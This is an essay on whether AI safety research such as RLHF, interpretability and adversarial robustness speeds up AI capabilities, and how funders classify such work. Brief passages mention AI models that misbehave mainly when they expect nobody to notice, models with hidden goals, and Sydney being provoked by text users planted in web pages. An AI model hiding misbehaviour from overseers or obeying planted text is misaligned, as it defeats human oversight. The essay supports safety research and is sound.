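
1. People wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. People ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network to predict which answers people would prefer.
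3. The team used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its answers got higher scores from the second network.

Contractors preferred answers from the resulting models, called InstructGPT, to those from an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 when InstructGPT had less than a hundredth as many parameters. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public tests of reading, common sense and translation. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original kind of training reversed part of this loss.

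The classification of this paper depends on which of those effects count:

| Effects that count | Change from GPT-3 to InstructGPT | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on public language tests | Lower on reading and translation, higher on one test of common sense | Safety, on balance |
| Helpfulness and following instructions, both on Hendrycks's list of general capabilities | Much higher | Capabilities |
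| Value to customers | Much higher | Capabilities |

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the method took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and made the models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. They concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. That conclusion would have been just as persuasive to a company with no interest in safety.

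Nor was greater obedience always safer. When the team told the models to produce toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

### RLHF and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Hendrycks charged that the alignment team's work on InstructGPT had been instrumental in making ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have. ChatGPT was pushing Google to compete harder in AI and drawing billions into rival projects, and he thought this was "decisively hastening" the risks that safety researchers were trying to reduce.

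Christiano replied that RLHF had so far mattered little to companies' revenue. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more important. He attributed most of the excitement about ChatGPT to how easily the public could use it, at a time when people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without attracting attention. He therefore thought critics should object to companies deliberately generating hype rather than to safety research that makes products more viable.

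His post also argues that avoiding RLHF would have gained less time than it seems, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then invested more suddenly once they noticed what the models could do. If so, RLHF affected the arrival of dangerous systems less than it affected the first few years of investment. But this depends on how completely the later investment would have made up for the delay, which nobody knows.

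In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Oliver Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. He was then happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%.

They still disagreed about how much the money would speed up AGI. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, AGI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does. Since he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, his figures imply that RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had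 brought it forward by a few days.

Two comparisons offer evidence of how much RLHF contributed, but neither isolates its effect. Christiano cited one of them, the modest difference between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, of which only the second was trained with reinforcement learning. But another commenter explained that the first had already been trained on the answers that human reviewers rated highest, so the comparison tests only the reinforcement learning step and not human feedback as a whole.

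Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot for its Bing search engine, which behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. He took this as evidence of what companies would have had without RLHF. However, an outsider had only guessed that Sydney was trained without RLHF, and Sydney also read web pages, where users were planting text to provoke it.

### Interpretability and the H3 paper

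Interpretability research studies the computations inside neural networks. Hendrycks said he could not name a time when it had made a state-of-the-art model more accurate, while Christiano thought its capabilities externalities were often far from zero. People on both sides have discussed H3, a component for language models, as a possible example of interpretability research improving capabilities.

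Most language models use attention, which compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models carry a running summary of the text instead, and the work grows only slightly faster than the length. They had been worse than attention at language, and *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used two small tests to find out why. In one, a model has to recall what came after a special symbol earlier in a sequence. In the other, it is given pairs such as "a 2" and "c 4" and has to recall which number went with a given letter. The paper then introduced H3, a state space model designed to pass both tests.

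The table compares H3 with an older state space model and with attention. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Recall after a symbol (%) | Recall of pairs (%) | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

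*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents H3 as a real case of interpretability research helping capabilities. Fu's team credited interpretability research by Catherine Olsson and colleagues with inspiring the tests, but they traced the test with pairs to a 2016 paper. They also wrote that linear attention, a relative of ordinary attention that needs less computation, loosely inspired H3's design. The sentence that the case study quotes as evidence of inspiration describes how an attention model could pass the test with pairs, not how H3 works. By the team's account, interpretability research helped them find out what state space models lacked, but most of the ideas for fixing it came from elsewhere.

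The size of the gain depends on which models are compared. On its own, H3 was much better than the older state space model, though still slightly worse than attention. With two attention layers added, both H3 and the older model beat attention alone, and their perplexities differed by only 0.2 points. Passing the tests that interpretability had inspired therefore accounted for little of the accuracy of the better-performing version of H3.

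Lawrence Chan, who had co-written an earlier post about publishing interpretability research, replied that several papers had credited interpretability with capabilities advances but that, as far as he knew, none had reached state-of-the-art models. Another commenter answered that interpretability had led to just as few lasting improvements in alignment, and that far more work used it for capabilities than for alignment. If both are right, interpretability has so far had almost no lasting effect on capabilities or alignment, and people have to judge the field by what they expect it to produce.

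### The total effect of safety research

People discuss RLHF and H3 because they are unusual, so they are poor guides to the typical effect of safety research. Christiano tries to estimate the total effect. He estimates that if a tenth of researchers worked on safety with no concern for externalities, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%.

He reasoned that if the same number of extra capabilities researchers would speed up progress by only about 3%, people who aren't trying to speed it up should add less. If progress were 1% faster, ten years of it would take about five weeks less.

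Christiano called this a rough argument and said people should look at the facts of each case. One weakness is that it describes a typical group of researchers, while most of the effects may come from a few projects. By Habryka's figures, RLHF alone shortened the time available before advanced AI by about as much as Christiano's upper limit for ten years of safety research, or by more.

The estimate also leaves out the companies that safety-minded people helped to build. Some critics argue that OpenAI and Anthropic account for so much of the past decade's progress that any estimate without them is far too low. Christiano distinguishes deliberate capabilities work from by-products of safety research. Applying this distinction would exclude much of that progress, but it means using researchers' aims to decide which effects to count.

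He made the estimate around the time ChatGPT came out, when AI systems did little research themselves. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses a newer plan to improve AI systems in the areas where their weaknesses hold back safety research, such as conceptual reasoning. The post warns that the same weaknesses plausibly hold back AI research in general, so progress on them would probably speed up both. A small safety team that succeeded could then have a much larger effect than its size would suggest.

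Nobody seems to have replaced Christiano's guess with a measurement. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* measures the reverse, how much safety papers depend on advances in capabilities. The share of papers that depended on frontier models fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. This supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's claim that researchers can study many safety problems without more powerful systems, though the share was higher among the most cited papers. The study also found that more capable models often made safety techniques more effective, a benefit that a complete account of a capabilities gain would have to include.

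### When someone else would have found it

Researchers who worry about spillover often hear that if they don't publish a result, someone else soon will. One researcher wrote in *Project Proposal* that this was the best argument for not worrying much, and guessed that the delay would probably be less than six months. The researcher had avoided some ambitious capabilities projects and had always seen someone else do them soon afterwards. But the researcher also worried that people might believe the argument because they wanted to continue their work, and knew of nobody who had tested it thoroughly.

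The history of sharpness-aware minimisation fits the argument, since two teams apparently developed very similar methods independently in the same year. But such cases are easy to notice, and nobody can list the ideas that a second team would have taken another ten years to discover.

If the argument is right, the gain counts as temporary rather than permanent. Suppose a method adds $k$ units of capability that others would have found after a time $T_k$, and $s$ units of safety that others would have found after $T_s$. A simple measure of the team's contribution is $k\,T_k$ of capability and $s\,T_s$ of safety. If $k$ and $s$ are both 1, and others would have found the capability gain in six months but the safety gain only in three years, then by this measure the team contributed six times as much safety as capability, even though its tables show equal gains.

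This calculation favours safety researchers, but it often won't apply when one method produces both gains. Whoever rediscovered the method for its accuracy would also get the robustness. The safety gain would arrive much later only if they failed to notice it or chose settings that removed it. Researchers can miss such a gain for some time. Nearly three years passed before anyone reported that sharpness-aware minimisation made networks harder to fool.

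A commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it made no difference for good or ill. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that most work in science and engineering has only this kind of effect. His reply is convincing, but it means that any harm from acting sooner counts too, and he agreed that people have to weigh that harm against the benefits.

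Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Habryka said that before ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. This didn't persuade Habryka, because Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety. To estimate how much safety researchers sped up RLHF, they needed to know what people without that motive would have done, which they couldn't learn from the results in the InstructGPT paper.

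Counting effects this way also distinguishes between papers with the same content. If two teams independently publish the same method and results a year apart, the first paper may have brought a capabilities gain forward by a year, while the second did not make it happen any sooner.

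## Rules that combine aim, content and expected effect

Funders have to judge proposals before they know which team will publish first or what other people will build from the results. Some researchers and funders have therefore tried rules that classify projects by what they study or how they would make AI systems safer, rather than by motives or measured effects alone. Some people would stop using a single label altogether.

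Three papers are good test cases for these rules: Goodfellow and colleagues' defence for digit classifiers, AdvProp, and Wu and colleagues' adversarial weight perturbation, the defence that closely resembles sharpness-aware minimisation.

### Ngo's objections to classifying research by impact

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI, argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems better than they describe research. A model's goals may or may not match human values, and the model may be more or less able to achieve those goals, but one research project can easily change both. He gives three objections to classifying research by its impact.

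One is that people can rarely tell what the impact will be. Early physicists studied the motions of the stars and ended up with laws for everything on Earth, and Darwin began with barnacles and finches and ended up explaining the evolution of all life. Ngo expects big advances in understanding neural networks to be similarly useful in many ways. He also lists alignment work that has advanced capabilities or plausibly will. RLHF made language models more obedient, but also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI systems whose work they can't check unaided, can catch misbehaviour, but will probably also become important for producing good training data. Methods for extracting information that a model contains but doesn't output might help AI systems use the knowledge about protein folding that is now hard to access in the weights of AlphaFold,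 which predicts protein shapes.

Ngo also objects that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more likely they are to consider most existing research useless or harmful. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an example and contrasts him with Christiano, who has defended work on RLHF.

Ngo thinks most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research, because it improves models in narrow domains and is unlikely to carry over to other tasks. He calls this applications research. Because there is so much of it, he finds some common comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading.

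Research is unpredictable, which is a good reason not to rely on expected effects when choosing projects, but people can still measure the effects afterwards. They can also agree on the measurements when their values differ. For example, people who disagree about AdvProp can still accept that it raised one network's accuracy by 0.7 points.

Ngo's point about applications research is a bigger problem for the arguments over robustness papers. Reading digits is a narrow skill, and even ImageNet accuracy looks narrow compared with what current language models can do. If Ngo is right, some of the gains that people have called capabilities spillover were too narrow to count as capabilities.

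### Worst cases and cognition

Ngo would rather judge research by its content, and he looks for two features.

The first is a focus on the worst case. Most machine learning research improves models' average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent misbehaviour that may be very rare and may happen mostly when a model expects nobody to notice. Ngo compares this to computer security. Ideally, every software engineer would build secure programs from the start, but highly secure systems need different skills and usually a team that puts security first.

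The second is an attempt to understand a model's cognition, meaning what goes on inside it, and not just its behaviour. Ngo considers a broader criterion, scientific understanding of deep learning, but thinks it lets in too much. He expects most scientific work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights, to produce better optimisers and little understanding of the resulting models. (Sharpness-aware minimisation, which came with a theorem about generalisation and was mostly useful for training better classifiers, fits this description well.)

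Ngo takes the narrower criterion from the history of psychology. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that scientists could study only behaviour, and described language as a set of responses to stimuli. Noam Chomsky objected that this couldn't explain how people handle so many sentences that are new to them. Ngo thinks most machine learning researchers are still behaviourists about AI.

Together, the two criteria give a table, in which Ngo places typical kinds of research:

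| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Science of behaviour** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control (limiting and monitoring systems that may be misaligned) |
| **Science of cognition** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations (theory of how agents reason) |

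Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right corner and capabilities research as work near the top left, with a spectrum between them. He places adversarial robustness in the top right corner. He acknowledges rigorous scientific work on adversarial examples, but counts the field as engineering because he thinks the best defences are still fairly hacky.

In Ngo's table, adversarial robustness is two squares from scaling and two from agent foundations, moving one square at a time, so it is halfway along the spectrum. Counting squares is crude, and Ngo calls the placement of each field inherently subjective. But a reader can't clearly tell from the table whether a new defence is alignment or capabilities research.

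The table is more helpful for some individual papers. AdvProp trains on worst-case changes to images, but its developers wanted better average accuracy, so judged by that aim it is average-case engineering, close to scaling. The table also separates two methods with very similar formulas, because adversarial weight perturbation belongs in the top right corner and sharpness-aware minimisation somewhere on the left.

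It can do this only because "content" includes what researchers try to improve, which is close to their immediate aim. When Zhang and colleagues recommended sharpness-aware minimisation as a light defence, the algorithm stayed the same, but research on it moved towards the right of the table.

Goodfellow and colleagues' paper belongs in at least two squares. Their defence is worst-case engineering. Their explanation, that attacks work because networks behave too much like linear functions, is science. It concerns how networks compute their answers but doesn't involve goals or beliefs, so people could disagree about whether it is a study of cognition.

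Adversarial training is a worst-case method only in how it treats each image. Mądry and colleagues' formula uses the worst change to each image, but averages the resulting loss over all images. A network can therefore do well by this measure and still fail on a few images that matter a great deal. Ngo is more concerned with these rare failures.

### Further axes, and Ngo in 2026

In a published review of Ngo's post, the reviewer approves of both criteria but would reword them and add others. The reviewer prefers "gears-level" to "cognitivist" because research can look inside a model and still be superficial, for instance by reporting only that changing a setting improves performance. The reviewer also prefers "robust" to "worst-case", partly because it isn't clear what an "average case" averages over. A fragile method is good enough if people can tolerate failures and fix the system after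 each one, but they need a robust method when even one failure would be unacceptable.

The review adds two axes. One separates research on both humans and AI from research on AI alone, since aligning a system with people requires some idea of what people want. The other separates precise statements from vague ones, although the reviewer isn't sure that precision needs its own axis.

By these standards, adversarial training is precise but fragile. Even with Wu and colleagues' improved defence, the model classified little more than half of the attacked images correctly in one of their CIFAR-10 tests. None of the three papers is about what people want. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation does well on the gears-level axis because it gives a mechanism and led to a faster attack.

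More axes describe a paper more fully, but they also create more ways for it to do well on one and badly on another, and the review doesn't give weights for combining them. The reviewer argues for favouring the robust, gears-level end because research at the other end is often enough to advance capabilities but unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. This argument is about likely effects, so the reviewer is using the content of research as a proxy for effects that nobody can measure yet.

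In February 2026, Ngo included "alignment research" in a list of concepts so vague or confused that they make it hard to think clearly about AGI (*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo, 2026). He linked the phrase to his 2024 post but didn't revise the table or the criteria. He had already called the concept fairly confused at the start of the 2024 post, but he offered definitions there because he expected people to keep using the term.

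The newer post weakens one possible reason for adopting his table. Ngo now thinks alignment researchers spent too much effort making their ideas acceptable to mainstream machine learning researchers, including in his own earlier work. Someone who agrees won't mind much if a university department can't tell which square a paper belongs in, but this has to matter to a public funder that relies on outside reviewers.

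### The main route to safety

The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems instead considered how a project would make systems safer. Its call for proposals excluded work that would raise safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard measures "unrelated to safety", such as accuracy.

People have disagreed about how much this excludes. On a broad reading, it rules out any research with large capabilities externalities. On a narrow reading, it rules out only work that makes systems safer by making them less incompetent. The programme could then still have funded a tool for understanding models, even if the tool turned out to help capabilities more than safety.

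The wording favours the narrow reading. "Primarily" refers to where the safety gain comes from, and the sentence sets no limit on how much performance may improve. A project with a tiny capabilities gain would still fail if that gain was the main reason the model became safer. The call even lists ways of improving a system's performance by directly adapting its internal logic among the things that safety may require.

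To apply the rule to a finished method, someone has to estimate how much of the safety gain came from better ordinary performance. Taori and colleagues' trend line offers one way to do this:

$$\text{share due to accuracy}=\frac{\text{robustness gain that the trend line predicts}}{\text{robustness gain that the method produced}}$$

If "primarily" means more than half, a method fails when this share is above 50%. AdvProp on EfficientNet-B7 therefore fails on difficult photographs, where the share is about 87% (6.1 of 7.0 points), but passes on the corruption score, where it is about 14% (0.9 of 6.5).

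The other two papers need no such calculation. Weight perturbation sometimes made networks more robust while lowering their clean accuracy, so higher accuracy can't explain the added robustness in those cases. In the digit experiments, error on ordinary digits was already around 1%, so reducing it further could hardly account for a 71-point fall in error on attacked digits.

All three would still have been poor candidates for a grant. The programme separately excluded work against adversaries, such as weight perturbation and the defence against attacked digits. It also excluded proposals that did not focus on safety, which would rule out AdvProp as its developers described it. None of the three cases would have been decided by the sentence about downstream effects, which comes closest to settling the dispute over capabilities spillover.

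A determined applicant might have got around the exclusion of adversaries. The call invited work on extreme events and on testing systems in "appropriately pessimistic" conditions, and a worst-case change to an image can represent very bad weather as easily as an attack. But applicants also had to explain in plain English what they meant by safety, under what conditions it would hold, and how they would test it. The foundation returned without review any proposal that lacked a required section, and it required experiments on an actual system for grants above $800,000.

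Program officers, usually with three to ten outside experts, then reviewed the proposals. Under the foundation's general instructions, reviewers were to consider what applicants wanted to do, why they wanted to do it and how they would know if they had succeeded, so in practice they had to judge aim, content and expected effect together.

### What safety funders wrote in 2025 and 2026

Later funders have mostly defined their scope by topic or aim. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, stars its favourites, and warns of a high bar for a few others. It is also open to some projects outside the list. Applicants may have to connect their proposal either to the safety of AI agents at about human level or to methods that would still work on superintelligence.

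In this list, adversarial machine learning means something different from what it meant to Goodfellow and colleagues. One team tries to make a language model, or a system built on one, follow a safety specification very reliably, and another team looks for cases where it doesn't. A defence for digit classifiers does not fit that description. One of the starred areas is alternatives to adversarial training, on the grounds that adversarial training has failed to produce agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals. This area includes latent adversarial training, which alters a model's internal signals instead of its inputs. Weight perturbation is fairly similar, so a version for language models might have been eligible.

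In its longer descriptions of these areas, Open Philanthropy says that new tests of whether agents can be made to misbehave competently should ideally also measure any loss of general capabilities. Such a loss matters because an agent that has become useless will pass many safety tests. Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend measuring both safety and general capabilities, but they are looking for a rise in capabilities.

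The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has described a single funding programme, the Alignment Project, in terms of both aim and effect. AISI's *Our priority research areas* says that eligible projects "will aim to address" one of two problems: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that the programme funds research which "contributes to" alignment and control. If both are read literally, a well-meant project that achieved nothing would meet the first description but not the second. The difference probably mattered little to applicants, because the guidance refers them to the research priorities for the full scope.

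These calls, like the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 requirement of a clear safety motivation, show how much funders still depend on aims and topics. The Center for AI Safety's rule against projects that improve general capabilities is stricter than any of these. The center gives away processor time on its compute cluster, so it may find it easier to turn down a borderline project than a funder trying to attract people to a new field would.

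### Listing effects separately

Some people would drop both labels because AI poses many risks, and research can reduce some while making others worse. They think a reviewer should write down a result's effect on each risk and benefit, and that "safety research" should be at most an honorary title for work that does more good than most.

Scalable oversight gives AI systems more accurate feedback, so they are less likely to learn the wrong objective from their trainers' mistakes. It also makes the systems easier to sell, which could lead to misuse and arms races between companies or countries sooner. Calling it only safety research or only capabilities research leaves out one of these effects.

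Listing effects separately also reveals effects of the three papers that neither label covers. Goodfellow and colleagues published both a defence and a fast way to attack image classifiers. Researchers needed the attack to train and test defences, but other people could misuse it. The attack isn't a gain in general capabilities, so it wouldn't be included in a capabilities score.

Weight perturbation has a different kind of hidden drawback. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on how much an attack could change each pixel, it raised accuracy under attack by 2.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.6, compared with the previous defence. Both tests classify that result as safety research, since the aim was defence and capabilities did not rise, even though a classifier that makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures is less safe when it isn't under attack.

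If a fraction $a$ of the pictures are under attack, the change in the overall error rate, in percentage points, is

$$3.6\,(1-a)-2.6\,a$$

This is negative only when $a$ is more than about 58%. If only one picture in a hundred is under attack, a mistake on an attacked picture would have to be about 137 times as costly as an ordinary mistake for the new defence to be worth using. That might be true of a camera guarding a bank vault, but it is unlikely to be true of one that sorts holiday photographs. (On SVHN, the house numbers, both kinds of accuracy rose and there was nothing to trade off.)

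AdvProp's list would include resistance to weak attacks, which its developers could not have listed at the time because Taori and colleagues measured it later.

The main drawback is that a funder with one grant to give still has to combine the entries into one judgment. Ngo's point about disagreement applies here, because people who rank the risks differently will weigh the same entries differently, though they can at least see which entries they disagree about.

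### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Usable before the work is done | Checkable by outsiders | Hard to game | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's two criteria | Yes, from the research plan | Partly, because placing a project takes judgement | Partly, because researchers can describe average-case work as worst-case | No, as Ngo expects the table to change |
| Main route to safety | Only as a forecast | Yes, given results and a good trend line | Partly, because researchers can choose the benchmark | Partly, because ordinary methods improve |
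| Funders' topic lists | Yes | Mostly | No, because rewording a proposal is easy | No, because priorities change |
| Separate effects | Only as a forecast | Yes, for measured effects | Partly, because researchers can leave effects out | Mostly, because old measurements stay true |

The rules easiest to use in advance are generally the hardest to check. Ngo and Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, have argued about whether alignment research should be easy to check. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) complains that alignment researchers can't say clearly what would count as progress, so the field relies on the opinions of a few leading people.

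His remedy applies to alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden goals or bad behaviour. An AI agent does the audit, and researchers measure whether a new tool helps the agent find more of the problems. For example, someone who invents a way to compare two models could test whether it helps the agent discover that one of them has become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Researchers can then judge the tool without asking what its inventor wanted or which cell of a table it belongs in.

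Ngo strongly disagreed. He thinks great science produces new ways of describing the world that can't be compared numerically with the old ones, and that chasing numbers is part of what is wrong with machine learning. Marks replied that a real insight should let people solve a problem that nobody else can, as atomic physicists showed when they built a far more powerful bomb. Ngo answered that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it will solve. Before Darwin thought of evolution, for example, it would have been very difficult to list the puzzles it would explain.

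Each is right about a different kind of work. A defence against attack is supposed to solve a problem that people can state in advance, and accuracy under a strong attack is a reasonable measure of its success. A theory of why networks are easy to fool is harder to score, although Goodfellow and colleagues' theory led to a faster attack that others could try.

Numerical results can also be gamed. Kurakin and colleagues' defence worked against single-step attacks but failed against a stronger attack, and a less careful team could have reported only the first result. Marks has a similar worry about auditing. He knew of only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, which researchers had deliberately trained to have a particular goal, and he fears that auditing tools might come to work only on models like it.

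Verdicts under both Ngo's criteria and the main-route rule change over time. Ngo points out that the typical adversarial attack used to be on an image classifier and is now a jailbreak, and he expects future attacks to make models actively try to cause harm. A robustness paper from 2014 is therefore further from the centre of alignment research than its place in his table suggests. Under the main-route rule, the verdict depends on which methods people regard as ordinary. For example, AdvProp's resistance to corruption looks much less impressive once RandAugment counts as ordinary training.

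People can add to a list of separate effects without withdrawing earlier entries. For example, the 2023 finding that sharpness-aware minimisation makes networks harder to fool would have gone on the list beside the accuracy gains from 2020.
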